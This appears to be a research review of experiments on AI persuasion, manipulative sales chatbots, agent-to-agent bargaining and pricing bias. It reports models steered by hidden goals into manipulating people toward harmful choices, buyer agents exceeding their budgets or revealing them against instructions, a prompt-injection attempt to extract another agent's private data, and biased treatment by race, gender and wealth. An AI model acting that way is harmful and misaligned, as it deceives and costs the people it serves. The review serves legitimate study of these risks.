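Whether the chatbot gave good or bad advice depended on which fund its instructions told it to promote. It outperformed the untrained advisers when promoting either the better or the worse fund. Its lead over the professionals was smaller, and when both promoted the worse fund, the difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

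Being able to choose well without advice did little to protect investors from a chatbot's persuasion. Among those who invested 67 tokens or more, 87.7% picked the better fund without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of them may have been following a rule of thumb, such as choosing the lower percentage fee, which is easy to argue someone out of.

Investors who used the bank's chatbot followed its advice just as readily, even though they knew that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on their choice. However, Greubel and colleagues did not tell them which fund earned the bonus, so they couldn't tell which way to discount the advice. A customer haggling over a laptop can tell, because the shop always wants a higher price.

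### Hidden goals and instructions to manipulate

Two other teams compared a model given only a hidden goal with one also given manipulative tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, presented 116 people with imaginary purchases of a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes from an online shop. Each purchase had one option that suited the stated needs and budget and three harmful ones: a suspiciously cheap product available only for pre-order, a product with needless features that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

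People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o. One version of the model tried to help them. A second had the hidden goal of steering them to a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of 11 tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

People using the helpful version moved to a harmful option, or from one harmful option to another, in 28% of cases. This happened in 61% of cases with the hidden goal and 60% with the tactics as well. People moved towards the best option in 32% of cases with the helpful version and about 5% with the other two. The pattern was similar among a further 117 people who discussed emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Harmful shifts occurred in 13% of their cases with the helpful version and about 42% with either manipulative version.

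Most people found the manipulative agents helpful. When invited to comment on the purchase conversations, none of those who had talked with the helpful version mentioned signs of influence, compared with 13% for the hidden-goal version and 29% for the version with tactics.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm, which seems right. But their experiment does not show that manipulative tactics add nothing, because it compared a model given a list of tactics with one that was free to think of its own and was told to consider each person's vulnerabilities.

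The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues compared AI persuasion with and without instructions to manipulate. In its finance experiment, 3,309 people in Britain, the United States and India divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a risky one. A control group read cards that favoured one fund. Two other groups talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly favoured one fund. It had instructions to use manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive the other. In a parallel experiment, 3,189 people chose between two invented health supplements.

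The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on switching include only people who had at first leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the favoured fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked a small bonus on their chosen investments | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the favoured supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
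| Gave up bonus money to try their chosen supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

For the funds, the model that was told not to deceive changed almost as many minds as the manipulative one. People also rated the two versions almost equally (3.80 and 3.82 out of 5) for putting their interests first. For the supplements, however, the instruction to manipulate made a difference of 14 points. But the manipulative version did not make people significantly more willing to give up money for a supplement.

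### How often a tactic appears and how far it works

Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" for how often a model uses manipulative tactics and "efficacy" for how far people change their beliefs or behaviour. With the laptop, one agent might invent a rival buyer in one conversation out of a hundred and persuade the customer each time, while another might do so in every conversation and persuade nobody. Counting lies would make the second agent look a hundred times worse, although only the first costs customers money.

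The study counted tactics only in conversations about public policy, a third part of the project. The model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its messages when it was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions. Another language model counted the tactics, with an accuracy of about 95% on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones.

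People changed their minds less often when a model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it cast doubt on other sources of information. This doesn't prove that guilt backfires, because a model may use it only when someone is already refusing to change their mind.

The next table compares the main tactics. The second column shows how many percentage points more often the persuading chatbot in the book experiment used each tactic for sponsored books than for other books. For criticism and flat descriptions, it shows how many points more often the chatbot used them for the other books. The third column shows how often the GPT-4o agent with the list of tactics used each one in the imaginary purchases.

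| Tactic | Gap between sponsored and other books | Share of messages about purchases | Link with people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about the alternatives | 55 points | Not counted | Strongest |
| Flat descriptions of the alternatives | 42 points | Not counted | Strong |
| Tailoring to the person | 65 points | Not counted | Moderate |
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points | Not counted | None found |
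| Plausible praise with no source | 43 points | Not counted | None found |
| Invented facts | 3 points | 4% | None found |
| Pleasant associations | Not counted | 30% | Not measured |
| Flattery and charm | Not counted | 14% | Not measured |
| Urgency | Not counted | 3% | Not measured |
| Guilt | Not counted | 2% | Negative, in policy conversations |

None of these experiments randomly assigned a single tactic, so none proves that any tactic works on its own. They show that a model with a goal can change people's choices, and that it uses several tactics while doing so. The evidence on urgency and flattery shows only that models use them. In the book experiment, invented facts were so rare that it could easily have missed an effect, and superlatives were so common that there were few cases without them for comparison.

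The best-supported tactic is warning buyers only about the alternatives. Salvi and colleagues found that, with other tactics held constant, people were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot attached warnings to every alternative and to no sponsored book than when it treated all books alike. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for tailoring.

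A second comparison supports this. When instructed to hide its persuasion, the chatbot wrote more evenly about the alternatives, and the share of people choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. Differences in tactics accounted for a little over half of that fall. The instruction changed several things at once, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selective description, but it is better evidence than a correlation alone.

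Simple advice may be more effective than any of these tactics. In the fund experiment, investors were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the promoted fund when the chatbot gave a clear recommendation, and 11 points less likely when it made arguments about risk, which were irrelevant to the choice. These are again correlations, but they fit the finding that a chatbot can mislead people without flattery or threats.

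### Reasons to doubt the results

One fair objection to these experiments is that the participants had little to lose. The shopping decisions that Sabour and colleagues studied were imaginary, and most of the book readers would have swapped their book for a dollar. The fund experiment used real money, but its payment formula implies that someone who invested everything lost about 6 pence on average by choosing the wrong fund, and never more than about 9 pence. Many sensible people would take the chatbot's word rather than do the arithmetic for that amount, but they might take more care over a $50 discount on a laptop.

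A weaker objection is that the conversations were short. Investors in the fund experiment most often sent a single message, so the chatbot's influence did not depend on repeated pressure. But a single session can't show whether customers learn to distrust a shop's chatbot after a bad purchase.

The models also had instructions to steer people, which limits what the experiments show about ordinary assistants. Without them, the book chatbots described sponsored and other books in nearly the same way. This limitation matters little for a shop's agent, which does have instructions to sell.

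AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with a chatbot. One version answered requests for a diet plan by recommending a particular calorie-tracking app as though the advice were impartial. Many participants said the AI had influenced their decisions. People's resistance to salespeople is harder to assess from this experiment, because many participants had no reason to think the chatbot was selling anything.

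The warning in the book experiment and the disclosure in the fund experiment made little difference, which suggests that knowing about a commercial interest doesn't by itself make people much more resistant. However, the participants couldn't easily act on their suspicions. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look up the books elsewhere, and participants in the DeepMind study could not leave the browser window. A real customer can check a rival's price in another tab.

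### What the results suggest about haggling

The closest evidence on how much people pay comes from an experiment that researchers describe in ProMarket. Each of 265 people had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and those who used conversational AI for advice tended to spend more without getting better products. The purchases were real, but choosing a more expensive item is different from paying more for the same one.

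In the experiments on books and supplements, persuasion changed which product people preferred but did not significantly change how many would give up money for it. A haggling seller needs the second effect, because the product is already chosen and only the price is open. The 34-point effect on book choices is therefore a risky basis for predicting higher prices.

An agent could still raise the price by criticising the customer's alternative. Suppose the shop's agent suggests that the rival across the road is slow to honour its warranties, and the customer comes to see the rival's offer as $40 worse. The customer would then pay up to $940 instead of $900, and the price halfway between the shop's minimum and the customer's maximum would rise from $750 to $770. If the suggestion is false, a customer who pays $770 believes they have gained $170 but has gained only $130. At $920, they would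 think they had saved $20, although they could have paid $20 less across the road.

This kind of persuasion should work best when the alternatives are hard to compare. A new, sealed laptop is the same in every shop, so the agent can cast doubt only on the rival seller, its warranty or its delivery. With a used bicycle, the agent can also question the condition of every other bicycle the customer has seen.

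## Customers represented by agents of unequal strength

A customer who fears being talked into a bad deal could send an agent to haggle instead. The agent has no children to feel guilty about, can look up competitors' prices and won't tire of asking for a discount. But the shop's own agent may be better. Several teams have had models of different strength bargain with each other as buyers' and sellers' agents. None of these experiments compares customers who use an agent with customers who haggle alone, so they show how much difference a better agent makes but not whether a customer should use one at all.

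### The same goods in four markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. The agents advertised goods, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, and nobody could step in or approve a purchase.

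Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel, with the same employees and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. They did not learn which market was real, or how the four differed, until they had answered a survey.

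Because the same goods appeared in every market, Anthropic could estimate how the choice of model changed the outcome for a given item or person.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more | Very unlikely |
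| Share of listed items sold | 6.6 points higher | Borderline |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | Quite possibly |

A couple of dollars is a lot in a market where the median price was $12. But the two effects almost cancel out when both sides have the same model. These estimates imply that if buyer and seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents. A customer who switches to the better agent saves $2.45, but loses that advantage if the seller switches too. The price is about $5 higher when a Haiku buyer faces an Opus seller, the worst pairing for the customer, than when an Opus buyer faces a Haiku seller.

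The price gap was sometimes much larger for single items. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent acting for the same owner sold it to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Part of that difference came from the opening price. Opus asked for $60, and several interested agents bid the price up, whereas Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down. This fits the experiments with profit-trained agents, in which the opening offer seemed to matter more than the arguments.

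These price comparisons cover only the deals that went through, and Anthropic did not choose who traded with whom. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, the estimates overstate their skill at haggling. The distinction matters less to the person an agent represents, who benefits from either skill.

### Why people with weaker agents did not notice

People represented by Haiku agents got worse deals than people represented by Opus agents, but rated them just as fair. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4.

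The simplest explanation is that, as with the laptop, people can't tell from a price what the other side would have accepted. The bike's owner got $38 for something broken, which may be more than they hoped for, and couldn't tell from that deal that the same buyer would pay $65.

The employees had some chance to notice, since Anthropic showed them what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The agents had bought and sold different things in each market, and people may have cared less about a few dollars than about getting something they liked. The budget was also a gift, which may have made them less careful about prices.

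Still, this is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate preference. The fairness scale may also hide dissatisfaction. If its ends stood for the seller and the buyer, which Anthropic's description doesn't make clear, someone who sold for too little and paid too much would have given one low score and one high score, averaging about 4. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but they barely differed either.

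Shoppers would find a weaker agent's disadvantage harder to notice than the employees did, because shoppers see only one result instead of four. A customer whose agent buys the laptop for $880 knows this is $20 less than the rival's price. The customer would have to compare that purchase with someone else's on the same day to learn that a better agent would have paid $800.

### Instructions to bargain hard

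People without access to a better model might try to compensate by giving their agent tougher instructions. Some of the employees did, including one who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Claude then read all the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive sellers' items were not significantly more or less likely to sell. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, which could also be due to chance.

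The agents did act on their instructions. One employee, Rowan, asked for "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and his agent haggled for the bike while wiping away tears and holding its hat to its chest. Telling an agent to be "aggressive" probably made little difference because it was already trying to get a good price. The instruction doesn't help the agent judge which buyer is keenest or when to stop conceding, which a stronger model should do better. An agent that receives a very low offer can also deal with one of the dozens of others in the market.

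Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions, but its figures support this only loosely. The reported significance level for aggressive buyers implies a margin of error of about ±$4, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than $3, which is more than they saved by having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. As Anthropic acknowledges, a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found that how people prompt their agents does affect the results.

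The participants were also unusual, since they were volunteers at an AI company trading cheap belongings with colleagues. Every agent was a version of Claude, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. A company that deploys a sales agent isn't bargaining with colleagues it wants to stay friendly with, and it would probably put more effort into the agent's instructions than a volunteer answering questions for ten minutes.

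### What an agent knows about its user

A low price does not help much if the agent buys the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Because the interviews were short, the agents had to guess much of what their users wanted, and they could not go back and ask.

Anthropic measured this problem in a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Claude agents then pitched and haggled over the books on an open trading floor. The employees also ranked ten books themselves so that Anthropic could score how well the agents represented them.

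An agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 correctly, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and perhaps it is. But an agent could still win a negotiation and get a book its user liked less than the one it gave up. According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their users.

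Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did, though the instructions seem to have had some effect this time. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Financial Times report, states that agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better than others. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower on the list so that every agent could get one for its user.

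That was generous to the group, and colleagues swapping summer reading might well approve. But a customer whose agent was equally considerate towards a shop would get a worse deal. Anthropic is now exploring rules of conduct between agents, and one of the questions behind them is how much an agent should care about the other side.

Giving an agent more information about its user also creates a risk, because the agent may reveal it. In the all-Opus market, Rowan's agent announced to everyone that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. The owner's agent asked for $75 and they settled on $65. We can't know whether Rowan would have paid less if his agent had kept the budget private, but larger experiments have found that agents that reveal a budget can pay more as a result.

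### Strong sellers and weak buyers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain as both buyers and sellers, each against every other model and against itself. They collected 100 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, and used a random 50 in the main tests. The seller knew the retail price and GPT-4o's estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer knew the retail price and its own budget. The two agents could bargain for up to 30 rounds.

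The researchers gave the buyer five budgets for each product. If the laptop's $600 minimum were its wholesale cost, the budgets would be $1,200, $1,000, $800, $600 and $480. At $480 no deal could satisfy both sides, so the buyer's agent should have walked away.

The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's model did. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. On a $1,000 laptop, those differences would be $149 and $26.

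GPT-3.5 was the weakest bargainer of the nine, so this comparison could be misleading on its own, because a skilled buyer can't do much better than others against a seller that gives way to everyone. But a second comparison, with one of the strongest models, gives a similar result. It uses 39 cases in which all the pairings below reached a deal. DeepSeek-R1 is an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B are small open models from Alibaba. The last column applies each average discount to the laptop's list price.

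| Customer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Price of a $1,000 laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | $939 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | $970 |
| Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | $969 |
| Qwen-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | $949 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | $826 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-7B | 13.1% | $869 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen-14B | 11.3% | $887 |

Replacing GPT-3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 would save a customer about $31 against a strong seller, while the same change would gain a shop about $113 against a strong buyer. Buyers paid 14% less when the seller used GPT-3.5 instead of the strong model, which Zhu and colleagues describe as a fall in the seller's earnings. The shop's profit would fall by more than that. On a laptop that costs the shop $600, it would drop by a third, from $339 to $226. Shops therefore have a strong reason to invest in a good agent.

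The prices in the table also show how little an agent may achieve when it has no rival offer, as was the case for the buyers in the experiment. In four of the seven pairings, the laptop would cost more than the $900 that the shop across the road charges. An agent that finds the rival's price and is ready to leave would help the laptop's customer more than one that haggles slightly better.

One plausible reason the seller's model mattered so much more is that both sides knew the retail price, which acted as an anchor. A strong seller only had to stay close to that price, while a weak one gave in to almost any request for a discount. In Project Deal, where used goods had no agreed retail price, a better model was worth about as much to a buyer as to a seller. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained also shows that buyers can make a big difference. The imbalance that Zhu and colleagues found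 is therefore probably specific to their models and setup.

A seller also needs to close deals. GPT-4o-mini made the most profit per sale but lost too many sales, while GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models sold often but at thin margins. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 best balanced profit per sale with number of sales, and their total profits were 13.3 and 12 times those of GPT-3.5. A customer facing either of them would reach a deal fairly often, but seldom at a low price.

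Zhu and colleagues compared six models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally got bigger discounts as buyers and conceded less as sellers. This could disadvantage customers who rely on a small model on their phone when the shop uses a large one in a data centre.

### Agents that spend more than they have

A weak agent can pay too much or, worse, spend money its user does not have. Each buyer agent had instructions to accept a deal only within its budget, but some agreed to pay more.

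| Customer's agent | Deals over budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% |
| o3 | 2.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | 4.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 11.8% |

No model overspent when the budget was at or above the retail price, so these averages understate the risk for people with less money. If the averages weight every budget level equally, Qwen-7B must have gone over budget about a fifth of the time at the three lower levels.

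Bargaining skill does not fully explain the ranking. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator of the nine, yet it overspent several times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Respecting a limit seems to be a separate ability from getting a good price, and it is easier to teach. Training with a penalty almost eliminated overspending by Liu and colleagues' buyer. A payment system that blocks any payment above the customer's authorised limit would be safer still, because it wouldn't rely on the model to follow instructions.

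The seller agents made the matching mistake of agreeing to sell below cost. Qwen-7B did so in 7.9% of cases overall and in almost 18.5% when the buyer's budget was lowest. o4-mini did so only occasionally, and only when the buyer's budget was very low. A customer may be pleased to get a laptop at such a price, but the shop may try to cancel the sale if it notices the error.

Some buyers also failed by continuing to ask for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. This happened most often with weaker models on low budgets. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a malfunction, which is right if the budget is below the seller's cost. In other cases, persistence can be reasonable, because sellers in other experiments often claimed a minimum well above their cost. An agent that accepted every such claim would lose its user money, even though it would save them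 time.

### Why a bigger budget bought a worse price

When agents bargained in this experiment, the average discount fell as the buyer's budget rose. The gap between the best and worst results was nearly nine percentage points, which would be almost $90 on the laptop. Customers with larger budgets should be able to get at least as good a price as anyone else, because they can always decline to spend the extra money.

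Zhu and colleagues think the agents treated the budget as a target. Once the seller's price dropped below it, they tended to accept, even though they had been told to get the lowest price possible. If the laptop customer's agent has permission to spend $1,000 and the shop asks for $980, the agent may accept without bargaining further.

Part of the gap is arithmetic, however. An agent with an $800 budget can buy a $1,000 laptop only if it gets at least 20% off. Low budgets rule out small discounts, so they would produce larger average discounts even if every agent bargained equally hard. The experiment doesn't show how much of the nine points comes from reduced effort.

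At the highest budget, 20% above the retail price, all the models except the two from DeepSeek and the newer GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini sometimes paid more than the retail price, even though a larger budget is no reason to pay extra. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began with the seller asking how much the buyer could spend. The buyer answered, although it had been instructed not to reveal its budget unless necessary. The seller then named a price close to that figure, and the buyer agreed.

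An obvious defence is for customers to tell the agent a limit below their true one. Suppose the customer buying the laptop would pay $900 but sets the agent's budget at $800. The agent then can't agree to more than $800, and if the seller asks about its limit, an honest answer reveals less. But if the shop refuses to go below $820, the agent walks away from a price $80 below what the customer would have paid. People who understate their limits would have to accept losing a few deals, or ask the agent to check with them before it leaves.

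This defence works only if the customer controls what the agent knows. Zhu and colleagues point out that agents may be influenced by bank balances or spending limits. An assistant with access to its user's bank account could bargain less hard for a richer user, even if nobody told it to.

### Newer models and other kinds of strength

All nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested are old, and several made mistakes that their successors might avoid. The newest of them already stayed below the retail price when their budgets allowed them to pay more. But even if both sides use better models, one side's may still be stronger. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that special training can give a model a large advantage even over a recent general-purpose one, and a shop has more reason to pay for such training than an occasional customer does.

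Yale researchers compared current systems more directly by running 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models to find out which does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), published on December 5. Yale promises "some of the clearest answers yet", which implies that the choice of model still makes a difference. The announcement doesn't name the models or the winner, or show how much the choice affects the price.

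Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran the largest set of experiments. According to 凤凰网, she ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including some over employment contracts and leases. An earlier paper by Vaccaro and colleagues covers an international AI negotiation competition at MIT. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents in that competition got better results against other agents.

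This seems to contradict the slight advantage of ruthless agents in Project Swap, but the two results may be compatible, because a job or a lease involves several terms at once. A friendly agent may learn that the landlord cares more about the length of the lease than about the rent, and find a deal that suits both sides. When only the price is negotiable, a friendly agent has less to discover. Its warmth may still help a deal go through, which matters to a customer who wants the laptop more than another $20 off.

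Vaccaro's experiments also found tactics that would make no sense against a person. In one negotiation, an agent tried to get private information from the other agent through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message in the hope that the other model will follow them. If this worked on the laptop customer's agent, the shop would learn that the customer would pay $900. A human shopper might let the figure slip, but wouldn't reveal it just because a message told them to. So an agent can spare its user a guilt trip but also expose them to a kind of attack they wouldn't face if they bargained for themselves.

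Vaccaro sees two possible effects on inequality. A capable agent could give professional bargaining skill to people who never had the time to learn it or the money to hire a negotiator. But if the best agents go mostly to the people and companies with the most resources, they could add to their owners' existing advantage. Both could happen in the same shop. A customer with a free assistant might pay $870 for a laptop they would have bought for $900 on their own, while the next customer's better agent gets the same model for $800.

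## Different deals for different customers

One customer may pay $800 for a laptop and another $870 because the first has a better agent, or because the seller guessed from a name, an address or a question that the second would pay more. Human salespeople made such guesses long before software did, and some of the best evidence of this comes from car showrooms.

### The same script at 153 car dealers

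Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, sent 38 trained testers to haggle at 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other, and bargained over the same model of car. One was always a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. The testers were all about 30, had similar education, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and told the dealer they had their own financing. None knew the study was about discrimination.

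The testers waited for the dealer's opening offer and countered with an offer equal to an estimate of what the car had cost the dealer. At some dealerships, they then split the difference between the two sides' latest offers. At others, they raised their offer each time by a fifth of the gap between it and the sticker price. They stopped when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to bargain further, and they never bought the car.

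| Tester | Dealer's profit at the opening offer | Dealer's profit at the final offer | Final offer compared with white men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | |
| White women | $1,127 | $656 | $92 higher |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | $411 higher |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | $1,101 higher |

Of the three gaps, only the one for white women could be due to chance. Haggling with the same script cut the dealer's profit by an average of 45% for white men but only 15% for Black men. In 43.5% of the pairs, the dealer's first offer to the white man was lower than its final offer to the other tester.

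The size of each gap is less certain than its direction. Only five Black men took part. *Further Evidence of Discrimination* (Ayres, 1995) describes an earlier Chicago test in which dealers asked Black women for the highest markups, more than three times those for white men. Real customers also don't follow a script. Goldberg (1996) studied what American households paid for new cars and found no statistically significant difference between the average prices for white and minority buyers. However, prices varied more among Black buyers, and those who paid the most paid more than comparable white buyers. These findings can both be right if dealers open high with Black customers and those who haggle well bring the price back down.

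### Why a dealer might guess wrong and still profit

Ayres and Siegelman think much of the gap may be statistical discrimination, in which a seller uses race or gender as a clue to something it can't see, such as the customer's reservation price. Prejudice is another possible explanation, and testers heard openly racist or sexist remarks in about 4% of the tests. But Black testers did no better at minority-owned dealerships, and salespeople spent about 13% longer with the other testers than with white men, which would be surprising if they disliked those testers' company.

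Car salespeople call this kind of guesswork "qualifying the buyer". They look at a customer's clothes and current car, and ask whether the customer has visited other dealerships. In the Chicago tests, they were more than two and a half times as likely to ask how a tester had got to the dealership if the tester wasn't a white man. They also opened at the full sticker price with 9% of white men and 29% of the other testers. They may have expected white men to know that the sticker price was negotiable. In a survey from the period, 61% of Black respondents and 31% of white respondents believed that the price wasn't negotiable.

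Dealers could profit by quoting higher prices to Black and female customers, even though these customers were poorer on average than white men, because the most profitable price for a group doesn't depend only on what its average customer would pay. If a car costs the dealer $10,000 and all ten customers in one group would pay up to $11,000, the dealer should charge them $11,000. In another group, seven customers would pay up to $10,500 and three up to $12,000. Their average limit is slightly lower, at $10,950, but the dealer earns $6,000 by selling to three of them at $12,000 and only $5,000 by selling to all ten at $10,500. The dealer therefore quotes all ten $12,000, although only three would pay it.

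An AI agent trained for profit could learn the same rule without hostility towards anyone. It would need only practice customers whose willingness to pay varied in this way and some clue to each customer's group.

### Race and gender in a game between models

In *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Khaki and Choi looked for such differences when language models bargain with each other. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, played both buyer and seller in a game of haggling over a price. The agents were male or female and White, Black, Asian or Latino. In some games neither side knew the other's race and gender, and in others either the buyer or the seller did. The side that knew made more profit than it did when neither side knew.

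That result alone doesn't establish discrimination, because an agent that gained equally from every kind of opponent would produce the same result. Comparing groups is more useful. OwnYourAI's *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems*, a consulting company's summary of the study, reports that sellers who knew whom they faced earned $1.03 more from Latino buyers than from White ones. The gap is sizeable next to the seller's profit of $5.85 in the blind games. But the summary gives no margin of error, and both sides were copies of one old model, so the figure is a reason to test current sales agents rather than an estimate of what a Latino shopper would lose.

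Khaki and Choi also found that extra instructions to the buyer's agent could reduce the bias. According to OwnYourAI, telling the agent to pretend to be desperate and beg raised the buyer's profit by $6.13 to $6.65, about six times the gap between Latino and White buyers. But a White customer's agent can beg too, so the tactic closes the gap only if the customers who already get better prices don't use it. Customers who face discrimination would also have to fake hardship to get an ordinary price.

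A customer's own assistant may also treat people differently. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) audits the negotiation advice that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta give to people discussing jobs. In 80,000 queries, the researchers kept qualifications and experience the same and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. They conclude that the advice is biased by gender. Job negotiations differ from shopping, but a similar bias might arise there because almost every shopping assistant has its user's first name.

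### Flights for rich and poor users

The largest experiment on wealth tested recommendations at fixed prices, not bargaining. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, reports about 325,000 trials with 13 models acting as personal assistants. The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex. Half were wealthy and half were struggling financially, with jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods balanced across the two groups. In the flight trials, each assistant searched the same 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced between $91 and $883, and recommended five. Other trials covered health insurance and doctoral programmes.

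When the assistants could look up the user's profile, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users, the largest gap among the 13 models. GPT-5.5's gap was $92, and two very small models showed almost none. For flights, most of the difference came from recommending more expensive options to wealthy users. Compared with an assistant that knew nothing about its user, the assistants recommended flights that cost $85 more to wealthy users and flights that cost $51 less to poor users.

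Recommending a more expensive flight may be good service, since a wealthy traveller might well prefer business class. The $198 figure is also an average over several kinds of request, including one for the most comfortable flight. A gap is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. For that request, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, while the gaps for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 were only $20 and $21. Among these three models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, most clearly failed to follow the instruction, while the model with the largest overall gap mostly followed it. Stating a limit of $200 brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

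The assistants could also work out a user's wealth from emails. For example, an email about an annual tax filing mentioned $847,000 in capital gains in the rich user's version and $31,400 in wages in the poor user's. When Claude Opus 4.8 could open only two of the ten emails, the gap in flight prices was $248. When it could open all ten, the gap fell to $59, perhaps because emails about other matters diluted the financial ones.

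Real users' finances are rarely so easy to read, and a consumer product may behave differently. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the version the researchers tested differs from its shopping product. The experiment also can't show that an assistant would haggle less hard for a rich user, though that would be unsurprising, since agents with bigger budgets got smaller discounts in Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiments.

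### From a guess to a personal price

The laptop shop has a stronger motive to estimate what customers can afford than the customers' own assistants do. Suppose half of its visitors would pay up to $900 and half up to $700, and its minimum is still $600. If it has to charge everyone the same price, it should charge $900. It then sells to half of them and earns an average of $150 per visitor, compared with $100 if it charges $700 and sells to everyone.

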